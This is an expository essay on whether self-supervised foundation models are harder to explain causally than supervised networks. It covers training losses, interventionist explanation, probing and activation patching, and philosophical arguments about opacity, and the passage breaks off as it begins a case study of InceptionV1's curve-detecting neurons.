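# Can large unsupervised foundation models be explained as supervised deep neural networks can?

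## Causal explanation, supervised networks and foundation models

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the general shape of that arithmetic, and an automated training process sets the numbers inside it, called parameters. A network can have billions of parameters, and someone who can see them all can still have no idea why the network gave a particular answer.

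Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether anyone can overcome this opacity. Most had in mind networks that learn from labelled examples, such as photographs that people have sorted into cats and dogs. The language models behind today's chatbots learn first by predicting the next word in huge quantities of unlabelled text, and they are far larger than the older image classifiers. Whether this makes them harder to explain depends on how much the two kinds of training differ and on what an explanation has to provide.

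### How a network computes and learns

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, the rectified linear unit, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. If a neuron uses this function and has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 4 and an activation of 4. Inputs of 1 and 3 give a sum of −2 and an activation of 0.

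A layer is a set of neurons working in parallel, and a deep network stacks layers so that the activations of one become the inputs of the next. Without the non-linear step, the stacked weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, and depth would add nothing. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible output, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

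Training begins with parameters that produce useless answers. A loss function measures how bad each answer is. Gradient descent then computes, for all parameters at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps, the answers are good. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list what programmers typically fix beforehand: the number of layers and neurons, the connections between them, the non-linear functions, the loss and the learning algorithm. The list does not include how the trained neurons divide up the work, because no programmer decides that.

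### One loss, two sources of targets

In supervised learning, people supply the correct output for each training example. For a classifier, the standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which *Neural Networks* (2026) gives as

ℓ = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ

Here k runs over the possible classes, ŷₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The terms for the other classes are therefore zero, which leaves only the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the labelled class.

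A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position t in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write a loss for this which, with v running over the vocabulary, is

ℓₜ = −Σᵥ yₜ[v] log ŷₜ[v]

This time yₜ[v] is 1 for the token that comes next in the text and 0 for all the others, so the loss is again the negative logarithm of one probability, the one the model assigns to that next token. Training averages this loss over all positions.

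Jurafsky and Martin's toy example has a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the next word in the text is "all", the loss is about 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. A classifier choosing among four animals would also incur a loss of 0.82 if it gave the right one a probability of 0.44, and gradient descent would treat that loss in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin point out that their earlier chapters use the same loss for classification. During this phase of its training, a language model is a classifier with one class for each token in the vocabulary.

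The common term "unsupervised" is therefore misleading. "Self-supervised" is better, because every training step has a correct answer, which comes from the data itself. Any argument for opacity that rests on gradient descent or the form of the loss applies equally to both kinds of network, so if self-supervised models are harder to explain, the reason must be something else.

### What still differs

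The term "foundation model" comes from Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They define it as a model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Their examples include BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words, as in "I like ___ sprouts", and GPT-3, which learned by predicting the next word. They note that deep neural networks and self-supervised learning had both existed for decades, and their definition mentions no new kind of network or way of learning.

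Supervised networks and language models differ first in who decides the target. The makers of a labelled dataset draw up a list of classes and pay people to apply it, so there is a written standard for what each output should track. A language model's targets come from people who wrote web pages without knowing they were supplying them, and "correct" means only that someone's text continued that way. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may learn to associate professors with male pronouns. This association lowers the loss, though no one would have asked an annotator to teach it.

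The model also learns a broader range of things. Some arithmetic helps it predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", and some literary history helps it predict the author of *A Room of One's Own*. The trained model can then do tasks that its developers never specified. For example, a user can classify a film review by adding "The sentiment of this sentence is" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word, whereas a classifier trained on film reviews would do only that task. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a description in the prompt, an ability that, according to Bommasani and colleagues, its developers neither specifically trained for nor anticipated.

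The output is also more complicated. A classifier gives one answer, whereas a language model produces a probability distribution over tokens. A sampling procedure draws one token, the program adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. The choice of a particular word therefore depends partly on a random draw, and the network's internals can explain only the probability of that word given the preceding text.

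Foundation models also tend to be large. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Size and objective are separate properties, since a self-supervised network can be tiny, and engineers were pretraining image networks on labelled photographs for years before foundation models got their name. In practice they have grown together, because self-supervision avoids the cost of labelling and so made far larger training sets affordable. This makes it hard to tell how the objective affects explainability. An old image classifier and GPT-3 differ in objective, size, breadth of data and architecture, and any of these could be why people can explain one better than the other.

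Finally, the language models that people use have had further training after pretraining, here called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of it. Instruction tuning continues training the model with the cross-entropy loss, on a collection of instructions and suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of replies to the same text, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, usually by people. It makes replies like the accepted ones more likely, through reinforcement learning or a related method.

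| Training | Target | Source of the target | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | Class label | Annotators | Cross-entropy |
| Pretraining of a language model | Next token | The text itself | Cross-entropy |
| Instruction tuning | Suitable response to an instruction | A purpose-built collection of responses | Cross-entropy |
| Preference alignment | The better of two replies | Raters, usually people | Preference or reward |

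Most deployed language models thus combine different kinds of training, and "unsupervised" describes only the first stage. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate preference data with a question about how to embezzle money. One reply calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, and the other begins by suggesting fake expense reports. When a deployed assistant refuses such a request, the preference ratings are an obvious candidate for the cause, and an explanation that mentioned only next-word prediction would leave them out. It might also leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions that operators usually place before the user's text in the input. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long.

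### What a causal explanation has to supply

When a barometer falls, a storm often follows. Both depend on air pressure, and the barometer does nothing to the weather. An easy way to check is to push the needle down by hand, without regard to the actual pressure, and see whether storms become more frequent. They do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to separate observing a value from setting it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a low reading changes the probability of a storm when we observe it:

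P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm)

but leaves it alone when we impose it:

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

The philosopher James Woodward based his account of causation, interventionism, on this idea. C causes E if there is a possible intervention on C that would change E or the probabilities of E's values. The intervention must take over control of C from its usual causes, must not affect E by some other path, and must not be correlated with other causes of E. Giving patients a drug fails the second condition if they get better merely because they received a pill, since the intervention then affects recovery by a path that bypasses the drug's chemistry.

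A causal *explanation* needs more than one such fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes it as combining a generalisation about how E depends on C with the circumstances of the case, and as answering what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Such generalisations hold over a limited range. For example, a spring's pull grows in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it breaks. A claim about how a network handles a certain kind of sentence has similar limits, and a good explanation includes them.

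A person who has all of a neural network's parameters can answer any what-if question about its output by making the change and running the network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, nevertheless hold that such a complete mathematical description would be useless, on its own, as an explanation of behaviour in a specific context. They are right, and the interventionist account explains why. An explanation should leave out what makes no difference, as the explanation of a charged wire's electric field leaves out the wire's colour. The complete description leaves out nothing. People still lack a statement of the few things the output depends on, short enough to use for predicting cases they have not yet run.

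### Two different questions

"Why did the model do that?" can mean two things. Suppose a language model completes "The professor said that" with "he". A researcher may want to know which words in the prompt, and which activations inside the network, raised the probability of "he". Testing this takes little compute, because the researcher can replace "professor" with another word, or overwrite an activation, and run the model again. Or the researcher may want to know why training produced a model that behaves like this. Testing that involves changing the corpus, the loss or the ratings used later in training, and doing so in full means training another model.

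The distinction resembles one that the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon drew between the "etiological" side of explanation, which traces how something came about, and the "constitutive" side, which describes the internal mechanism that accounts for it. The two distinctions match only loosely, since an input is also part of the causal history of its output, but the comparison shows that either question can have a good answer while the other has none. A researcher might trace exactly how the word "professor" raises the probability of "he" without knowing which documents were responsible, or show that removing certain documents removes the effect without knowing anything about the activations involved.

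### From correlation to cause inside a network

Much early work on the internal workings of language models used probes. A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property, but the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, an observer could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) holds that probes are fundamentally unable to measure causal properties directly.

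A probe may read an activation that doesn't affect the output. Such an activation varies with the noun's number because both depend on the input, but the output depends on activations elsewhere. This happens in image networks as well. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cites work on vision models that count objects, in which the depth at which a probe can decode information can differ from the depth at which the network uses it.

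Testing whether the correlation is causal requires changing the activation. Millière and Buckner describe how Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT. The model had to choose a verb form that agrees with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds *are*". The researchers trained a series of probes to find the directions in activation space that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside it. They then moved the activation for the hidden verb to the wrong or correct side, altering as little else as possible, and observed which verb form the model chose. If BERT uses this information, moving the activation to the wrong side should increase agreement errors, and moving it to the correct side should reduce them. Millière and Buckner take the result to confirm that BERT does use it.

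A *feature* is a property that a neuron, or a direction in activation space, represents, such as a curve in an image or the grammatical number of a noun. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use the word for the internal component that represents the property. Properties and components need not match one to one, since a *polysemantic* neuron responds to several apparently unrelated properties. A leading hypothesis about why this happens, called *superposition*, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

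*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) defines a *circuit* as a subgraph of the network (a set of components and the connections between them) that is causally implicated in a specific task. Circuits form during training without programmers laying them out in advance, so researchers have to find them.

*Ablation* means removing a component, or fixing its activation, to see how the output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens it to lesion studies in neuroscience, which use damage to a brain region as a clue to its function. The researcher may set the activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input, and these choices can give different results. If the activation is never zero in normal use, setting it to zero might worsen the output just because later layers receive an unfamiliar value.

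*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another to test whether that activation accounts for the difference between their outputs. In Millière and Buckner's example, a language model completes "The capital of France is" and then "The capital of Germany is". The researcher reruns the Germany prompt, replacing one component's activation with its activation from the France run. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carries information that the model uses to pick the answer.

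The procedure is the same for a network trained on labels. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried it on a classifier of everyday sounds that was right on 88% of test recordings. They ran the classifier on a recording of rain but replaced the output of one module near the start of the network with that module's output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching either of the next two modules of the same type also flipped the prediction. Cirillo and colleagues conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for the vacuum-cleaner prediction. That seems fair for this pair of recordings, but the finding is modest, because every later layer then works from a mixture of the two recordings, and the test does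 not show which property of the sound made the difference.

Neither experiment depends on where the training targets came from, but model size does affect at least the amount of computation required. Patching needs a separate run for each component tested, and a large model has many components. Cirillo and colleagues describe a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all components at once from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. It multiplies the change in each component's activation between the two runs by the output's sensitivity to that activation. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, so it can be wrong where the network is strongly nonlinear between the two activations.

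## The arguments that deep networks are opaque

The worry that a computation can be too long for anyone to follow predates deep learning. Writing about computer simulations in 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every relevant element of it. Roughly, an element is relevant if it affects what one may claim on the basis of the process. Applied to deep networks, his definition gives the following argument. The brackets show whether each premise depends on labels, size or neither.

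1. A process is opaque to anyone who does not know all its relevant elements (neither).
2. A deep network's computation has too many elements for anyone to know them all (size).
3. Some of the unknown elements are relevant (neither).
4. Therefore deep networks are opaque to everyone.

The claim about relevance is the hard one to establish, and counting parameters does not settle it. The philosopher Juan Durán doubts it for simulations, because researchers need only the limited information that helps to justify a result. Humphreys also defined opacity relative to a person and a time, so a process that is opaque to someone this year may not be opaque to them next year.

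Kathleen Creel, another philosopher, divides transparency into three kinds. Someone may know that a program sorts names by repeatedly swapping neighbours (functional transparency) without knowing which lines of code do the swapping (structural transparency), or that a faulty chip spoiled yesterday's result (run transparency). Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies her scheme to deep networks:

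1. Functional transparency requires knowing which algorithm a system follows (neither).
2. A network develops its algorithm during training, and no programmer writes it down (neither).
3. Therefore no one can know which algorithm it follows.

The premises hold for a tiny classifier of handwritten digits as much as for a chatbot, but the conclusion does not follow from them. They imply only that people have to discover a network's algorithm by investigating it. Physiologists worked out how the heart pumps blood, although nobody designed it. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects the comparison with nature and denies that four standard accounts of explanation apply to deep networks as they would to any natural phenomenon. This is hard to accept for causal explanation at least, since researchers have intervened on the activations of BERT and of a sound classifier and observed what changed.

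### Parameters without assigned meaning

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge asked whether scientists who use a successful network come to understand the mechanisms behind their data. He distinguished *how-opacity*, which concerns how training changes the network in response to data, from *what-opacity*, which concerns what the network learned, meaning the properties of the data that drive its success. Complicated simulations also have how-opacity. He argued that only deep learning has what-opacity, because programmers put the information about what matters into a simulation, whereas a network learns it from the data.

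Part of his case is that a network's parameters have no assigned meaning. The equation for a damped oscillation is

X″ + γX′ + ω²X = 0

For a weight on a spring, X is the weight's position and γ reflects friction. The same equation can describe the concentration of a chemical, and then each symbol takes on a new meaning. Boge contrasts this with a small network that computes "exclusive or", giving 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and giving 0 otherwise. One set of weights that works is

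h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

Here y could stand for the truth of a sentence or the state of a circuit, depending on what the inputs stand for. The weights and biases, according to Boge, are just numbers that training adjusts. His argument is then:

1. A model helps people to understand a mechanism only if its parts represent something about that mechanism (neither).
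2. Parts of a model represent something only if people use them to do so (neither).
3. People do not generally give a network's hidden parameters any such meaning (neither, though size makes it less likely that anyone will try).
4. Therefore a trained network does not, by itself, explain the phenomenon it predicts.

The small network shows that this rules out little. The value of h₂ is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so a person can read it as "both". On that reading, fixing h₂ at zero should make the network fail only when both inputs are 1, and in that case it does give 2 instead of 0. Boge considered a similar objection, that some units in image networks respond to edges or hues. He replied that models are tools of conscious agents, and that a network's internal model is "literally nowhere" until scientists construct one. Even if he is right, the network can still be explained,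 because whoever constructs the account afterwards can test it by intervening, and the result does not depend on who assigned the meaning or when.

The same approach has worked on what-opacity. Boge describes an experiment in which Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained networks to recognise simulated traces of a hypothetical particle. They reweighted the data so that one physical quantity was evenly distributed and carried no information, then measured how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, the network did no better than chance once the reconstructed mass was removed. For the other, it still had some success until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly apart. The researchers found out what the network's success depended on without examining any neurons, but they had to know which quantities were worth removing.

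### Discovery without labels

Boge thinks scientists need three steps to get from a network's output to an understanding of the world. They have to decide what the inputs and outputs mean before training, establish what the trained network represents, and use background knowledge to connect that to a mechanism.

Particle physics is his main example. A detector produces a stream of bytes. In the first step, physicists interpret these as deposits of energy, join the deposits into tracks, and assign each track a particle type and a momentum. They then label simulated collisions that contain the particle they are looking for as "signal" and the rest as "background". In the second step, a network trained on suitable labels approximates a ratio of likelihoods. In the third, physicists interpret an excess of signal in real data as evidence of the particle.

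In 2014 Baldi and colleagues compared deep networks with shallow networks and boosted decision trees on this kind of task. The inputs were either low-level quantities, such as a track's momentum, or high-level ones that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. The shallow networks and trees did far better with the high-level quantities. The deep network beat them with the low-level quantities alone, and adding the high-level ones helped it only a little. Baldi and colleagues concluded that it was discovering the information in the high-level quantities by itself.

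Boge expects the trouble to come when physicists explore without a theory to guide them and therefore without labels:

1. Understanding a mechanism through a network requires all three steps (neither).
2. Labels come from existing ideas about the mechanism, which largely settle what the output represents and how it connects to the world (labels).
3. A network trained without labels lacks this connection (labels).
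4. In exploratory research, existing theories may lack the concepts that would supply it (neither).
5. Therefore such a network may make a discovery that no one can explain.

This could happen with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction indicates an unusual input. Farina and colleagues found that an autoencoder could detect anomalous collisions even when its training data contained some, provided there were not too many. If it singled out collisions that no theory predicted, physicists would have no name for what those collisions had in common. Boge recalls that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked "Who ordered that?" in response to the discovery of the muon.

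The argument is plausible, but it shows less about labels than it seems to. Labels give meaning to a network's output, but not to the intermediate steps that produce it. The labels for Baldi's network did not specify the mass of a decaying particle. Researchers could recognise what the network had learned because they had simulated the data from known physics. If a labelled network had relied on a quantity unknown to physics, the labels would not have helped them recognise it.

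Language models fit the argument badly. Their pretraining data has no labels, but it consists of words that already had agreed meanings before any network was trained on them. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", readers already know what the output means. In this respect, a language model is closer to a labelled classifier than to an autoencoder that detects events nobody has named.

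The gap can reopen when a network gives a familiar word as the answer to a question that scientists have not answered. Boge mentions a shallow network, trained on the text of scientific papers, that predicted which materials would prove to be thermoelectric (able to turn heat into electricity). When researchers tested it on papers from before various cut-off dates, between about 20% and 45% of its top 50 candidates turned up in later research, over periods of 3 to 18 years. A chemist can read a candidate's name, but the name does not explain why the material should be thermoelectric. Boge adds that the networks of the time could not put the concepts behind their discoveries into words. Language models now readily produce such descriptions, though the descriptions may not match the models' computation.

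### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, denies that opacity is the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon. She starts from Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the coins eventually separate into blocks. People can learn from this that mild preferences could produce segregation without knowing where a particular coin went or which programming language ran the model. But they need evidence from real cities to learn whether such preferences do produce it. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

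She then compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is strong. Deep Patient, trained on more than 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions from health records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that routine screening had made the frequency of tests uninformative. To Sullivan this suggests that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, so its link to the causes of disease is weaker. The third network predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women on a standard measure of accuracy, but it drew on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, and other evidence counts against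 the theory its makers wanted to support. Because the three networks differ in how much they help people understand but not in opacity, Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty explains the difference.

She mentions neither labels nor size in her premises, and her examples suggest that labels are not decisive. The mole and face classifiers both learned from labelled photographs but are at opposite ends of her ranking. Deep Patient, which learned its representation of patients without labels, is in between.

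Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, replied in 2025 that a strong link is not enough. His argument applies to a scientist who has trained a network, used it to predict some event, and wants to understand why the event happened:

1. Such understanding requires an explanation that is at least largely correct, and that the person accepts for good reasons and can reason with (neither).
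2. A network's success at prediction does not reveal whether it contains an explanation (neither).
3. Therefore someone who knows only that the network predicts well does not yet understand why the event happened.

A neural network that predicts a thunderstorm may rely on laws, causes or mere correlations, and scientists may not know which. A conventional weather simulation may be just as hard to follow, but scientists know that it contains the equations of fluid flow because they put them there. Beisbart discusses a network that researchers trained on the orbits of planets and from which they recovered Newton's law of gravitation. They had built Newton's second and third laws into the network, and he calls the result "explanation in, explanation out". He accepts that scientists can learn about causes by running a model many times. A machine-learning model of the climate, for example, reproduced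 the observed warming only when its inputs included the effects of human activity. Even then, researchers need to know that the input they change is not a proxy for some other cause that the model omits.

Beisbart's argument is stronger than Sullivan's here. Strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations would reduce link uncertainty but would not explain why anything happens. Sullivan's point still holds for networks that only suggest where to look. In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict a knot's signature, one of its properties, from its geometry. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and three geometric quantities accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians used these quantities to formulate a conjecture. The network's opacity does no harm in this case, because a proof of such a conjecture does not rely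 on the network.

None of this makes the network itself easier to explain, and Sullivan grants that hidden details can prevent people from understanding how a model works. Her idea of a link is still useful for explaining the network. A short account of a network is itself a model, the network is the phenomenon it models, and interventions on the network provide the evidence that links the two.

### Size and the order of training

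The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard asks which properties make the network itself opaque. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts inspecting it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x, and *training-opaque* if they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. He considers five properties that others have blamed for opacity.

He takes a transparent model, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. His two transparent models are a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of if-else rules, and a small naive Bayes classifier, which treats each clue separately and weighs it using frequencies counted in the training data.

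| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values vary continuously | No | No |
| Non-linearity | Outputs are not simple weighted sums of inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training proceeds through batches in some order | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

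Naive Bayes classifiers are already continuous and decision trees already non-linear, so neither property can be enough for opacity. Søgaard also combines two non-linear steps. Let f(x) be 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise. Let g(x) be 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and x otherwise. Working through the cases gives

g(x) = x, if x ≤ 15
g(x) = 4x + 3, if 15 < x ≤ 30
g(x) = 12x + 19, if x > 30

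Søgaard disagrees with Boge about instrumentality. He thinks an internal variable without an obvious meaning is a problem only when it combines too many inputs for a person to grasp. A decision tree, for example, remains clear if one of its nodes uses mass, the product of volume and density, instead of the two original measurements.

His argument about inference is:

1. If adding a property to a transparent model makes it opaque, the property is enough for opacity (neither).
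2. A decision tree or naive Bayes classifier becomes inference-opaque when it has millions of parameters (size).
3. Deep networks have millions or billions of parameters (size).
4. Therefore deep networks are inference-opaque.

A short film review may contain four positive words and two negative ones, and anyone can see which side wins. In a long enough review, the relevant words outnumber what a person can hold in memory. Training-opacity does not follow, because each parameter of even a huge naive Bayes classifier is a frequency that someone can calculate from the data. For that he needs another argument:

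1. A network's final parameters can depend on the order in which it received its training data (neither).
2. The finished parameters do not reveal that order or how each example contributed (neither).
3. Therefore the network is training-opaque, even if it has only two parameters.

Neither argument involves labels, so both apply to large image classifiers and language models alike. Søgaard also imagines a network whose random initial parameters, by an enormous coincidence, exactly match those that another network reached after long training. The two would be equally inference-opaque, although one had seen no data. A network trained with labels and one trained without them must likewise be equally inference-opaque if they end up with the same parameters. The training objective can therefore make inference harder to explain only by producing different parameters, and whether it tends to do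 so is an empirical question.

"On inspection" is doing a lot of work in these definitions, since researchers who patch activations are experimenting, not just looking. Training-opacity is partly a matter of record-keeping, too. Developers can save the order of the batches, and researchers can estimate the influence of individual examples. Søgaard does not regard opacity as the end of the matter. He compares explaining a network to summarising a book, in which a shorter summary is easier to grasp but more likely to mislead. If D measures how far a summary S departs from the network N, the aim is to minimise

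D(N, S) + λ × size(S)

where λ sets how much brevity is worth. He notes that researchers can remove 19 of every 20 parameters from some networks with little loss of performance. For a network with a million parameters this still leaves 50,000, which he considers far too many. By that standard, image classifiers with millions of parameters were already well past the point at which size makes a network inference-opaque. Size in this sense cannot separate them from foundation models, unless explanation keeps getting harder as networks grow beyond that point.

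Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, gives non-linearity a bigger role. He calls a model *fathomable* if a person can contemplate it all at once, and *intelligible* if a person can at least inspect it piece by piece. A large linear model is intelligible but not fathomable, while a deep network is neither. Søgaard replies that some non-linear rules are easy for anyone to understand, such as one that returns "confident" if a small model gives a probability above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise.

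This refutes the claim that non-linearity is enough to make a model unintelligible, but it does not show that non-linearity is harmless in a large model. In a linear model, raising one input by one unit always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the other inputs are. In the "exclusive or" network, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output if x₂ is 0 and lowers it if x₂ is 1. Even in a linear model with a million inputs, one number describes the effect of raising each input by one unit, while in a non-linear model that effect may differ for every combination of the other inputs. Søgaard's test adds one property at a time to a small model, so it cannot detect a difficulty that arises only when a model is both large and non-linear.

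He considers the objection that the five properties might produce opacity in combination. He replies that some deep networks lack one or more of them, and that small online random forests (sets of decision trees that learn from data as it arrives) are both instrumental and incremental but still transparent. He has also found no example of a small model that is inference-opaque, so he proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. A small transformer trained to add numbers is a good test, since it has all five properties except size. The hypothesis needs a definition of "small", because without one its defenders could say that any model that can't be explained is too large.

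### Arguments about foundation models

None of the arguments so far is specifically about foundation models. Bommasani and colleagues did make one in 2021, and it rests on the breadth of what such models learn:

1. A foundation model performs many different tasks (neither, though it depends on broad training data).
2. It may use separate mechanisms for separate tasks (neither).
3. An explanation of one mechanism does not cover the others (neither).
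4. Therefore explaining such a model may require a new explanation for every task.

The "one model–many models" question is whether a foundation model reuses the same mechanisms across tasks or has a separate one for each. GPT-3 could add small numbers and translate from English to French, and it seems unlikely that the same parameters do both. Small differences in wording may also matter. GPT-3's accuracy at judging film reviews changed when the prompt ended with "My overall feeling was that the movie was" instead of "Her sentiment towards the film was". If the model reuses a modest number of mechanisms, explaining it could be manageable. Researchers who had found the mechanism for addition, for example, could test whether the model also uses it to solve word problems. If every task has its own mechanism, researchers have to study each use of the model afresh.

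Bommasani and colleagues compare foundation models with task-specific networks only by reasoning about them, and do not measure how well the same method explains each kind. Their own example suggests that the problem predates foundation models, although broad data could make it much larger. An explanation may show that horizontal lines made a network read one handwritten digit as a 7 without establishing that the network uses such lines for every 7. A classifier trained on a thousand labelled classes might well have many mechanisms.

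Tan and Liu (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, go further and argue that the obstacles are permanent. They name three: scale, non-linearity and the influence of training data. The argument from scale is:

1. Any explanation that people can follow is vastly smaller than a foundation model (size).
2. Nothing so much smaller can explain the model faithfully (size).
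3. Therefore people cannot have a faithful explanation that they understand.

Some large systems have small, faithful explanations, so the claim that a small explanation cannot be faithful is too broad. The temperature and volume of a litre of air explain its pressure, even though the air contains more than 10²² molecules, because most facts about individual molecules make no difference to the pressure. A network might not have a similarly short explanation, but its size alone does not show this. Tan and Liu also object to using a larger model to explain a smaller one, since people would then have to explain the larger model. That would follow if people had to trust the larger model's explanations. If the larger model only proposes explanations, researchers can test each one by intervening on the smaller model, much as the mathematicians could prove a conjecture without trusting the network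 that suggested it.

Tan and Liu's argument from non-linearity is that small changes in wording, or in the course of training, can greatly change what a model does, while common methods give a single fixed explanation for each input. Neither premise depends on labels or size. One such explanation may therefore reveal little about nearby inputs, which is a good reason to state the range over which an explanation holds, but no reason to think that explanation is impossible. Tan and Liu also cite the "reversal curse", in which a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. They treat this as a sign of opacity, but the failure depends on the order of the words in the training text, and knowing that is a start on explaining it. Researchers have similarly used next-word prediction to explain some of GPT-4's errors with ciphers.

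The argument from data is stronger. Training examples affect a model in combination and in a particular order, and later examples can mask the effect of earlier ones (neither). Søgaard also makes the point about order, and illustrates it with the perceptron, a network with a single layer. Foundation models add to the difficulty because their corpora are far too large for anyone to test these combinations one by one (size, though of the data and not the model), and retraining to check an answer is expensive. Tan and Liu conclude that the exact contribution of an example is probably impossible to compute for a large training run. A rough estimate could still identify which kinds of document mattered.

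Tan and Liu never compare foundation models with smaller supervised networks, so their paper cannot show that foundation models face a barrier unique to them. Two of the three barriers they describe clearly also affect much older networks.

### Evidence that would test the premises

Several of these premises make claims that researchers can check by experiment.

| Premise | Held by | Depends on | Evidence that would count against it |
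|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden parameters have no meaning that helps to explain | Boge | Neither | Neurons or directions whose proposed meaning correctly predicts the effects of interventions |
| Labels connect a network to concepts that people already have | Boge | Labels | Equally interpretable features in similar networks trained without labels |
| No small model is inference-opaque | Søgaard | Size | A small network that no one can explain despite serious effort |
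| Large networks allow no faithful explanation that people can follow | Tan and Liu | Size | Short explanations of large models that survive tests by intervention |
| Separate tasks may use separate mechanisms | Bommasani and colleagues | Breadth of data | One component that does the same job in many tasks |
| No one can trace behaviour back to training data | Søgaard; Tan and Liu | Order and amount of data | Estimates of influence that correctly predict what happens after retraining |

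## InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on labels

Engineers at Google built InceptionV1 in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, about 120 of which are dog breeds. They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet that paid workers had labelled. The network has roughly seven million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 25,000 times as many. A group at OpenAI spent years studying InceptionV1's internal workings, and their results are a good guide to how far anyone has explained a supervised network.

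InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image or of the previous layer's output, and the network applies that neuron's weights at every position to produce a map of where the neuron's pattern occurs. If each set of weights counts as one neuron, InceptionV1 has about 5,800 neurons. Researchers name each neuron by its layer and number, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 in layer 3b, the fifth layer from the input.

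### Ten neurons that respond to curves

In mid-2018 Chris Olah, one of the OpenAI group, noticed that several neurons seemed to respond to curves at different orientations. The network had been trained to label things like cars and foxes, not curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) set out to show that ten neurons in layer 3b detect curves. This meant showing that the neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that often accompanies them, that they respond to many kinds of curves, and that they respond to little else.

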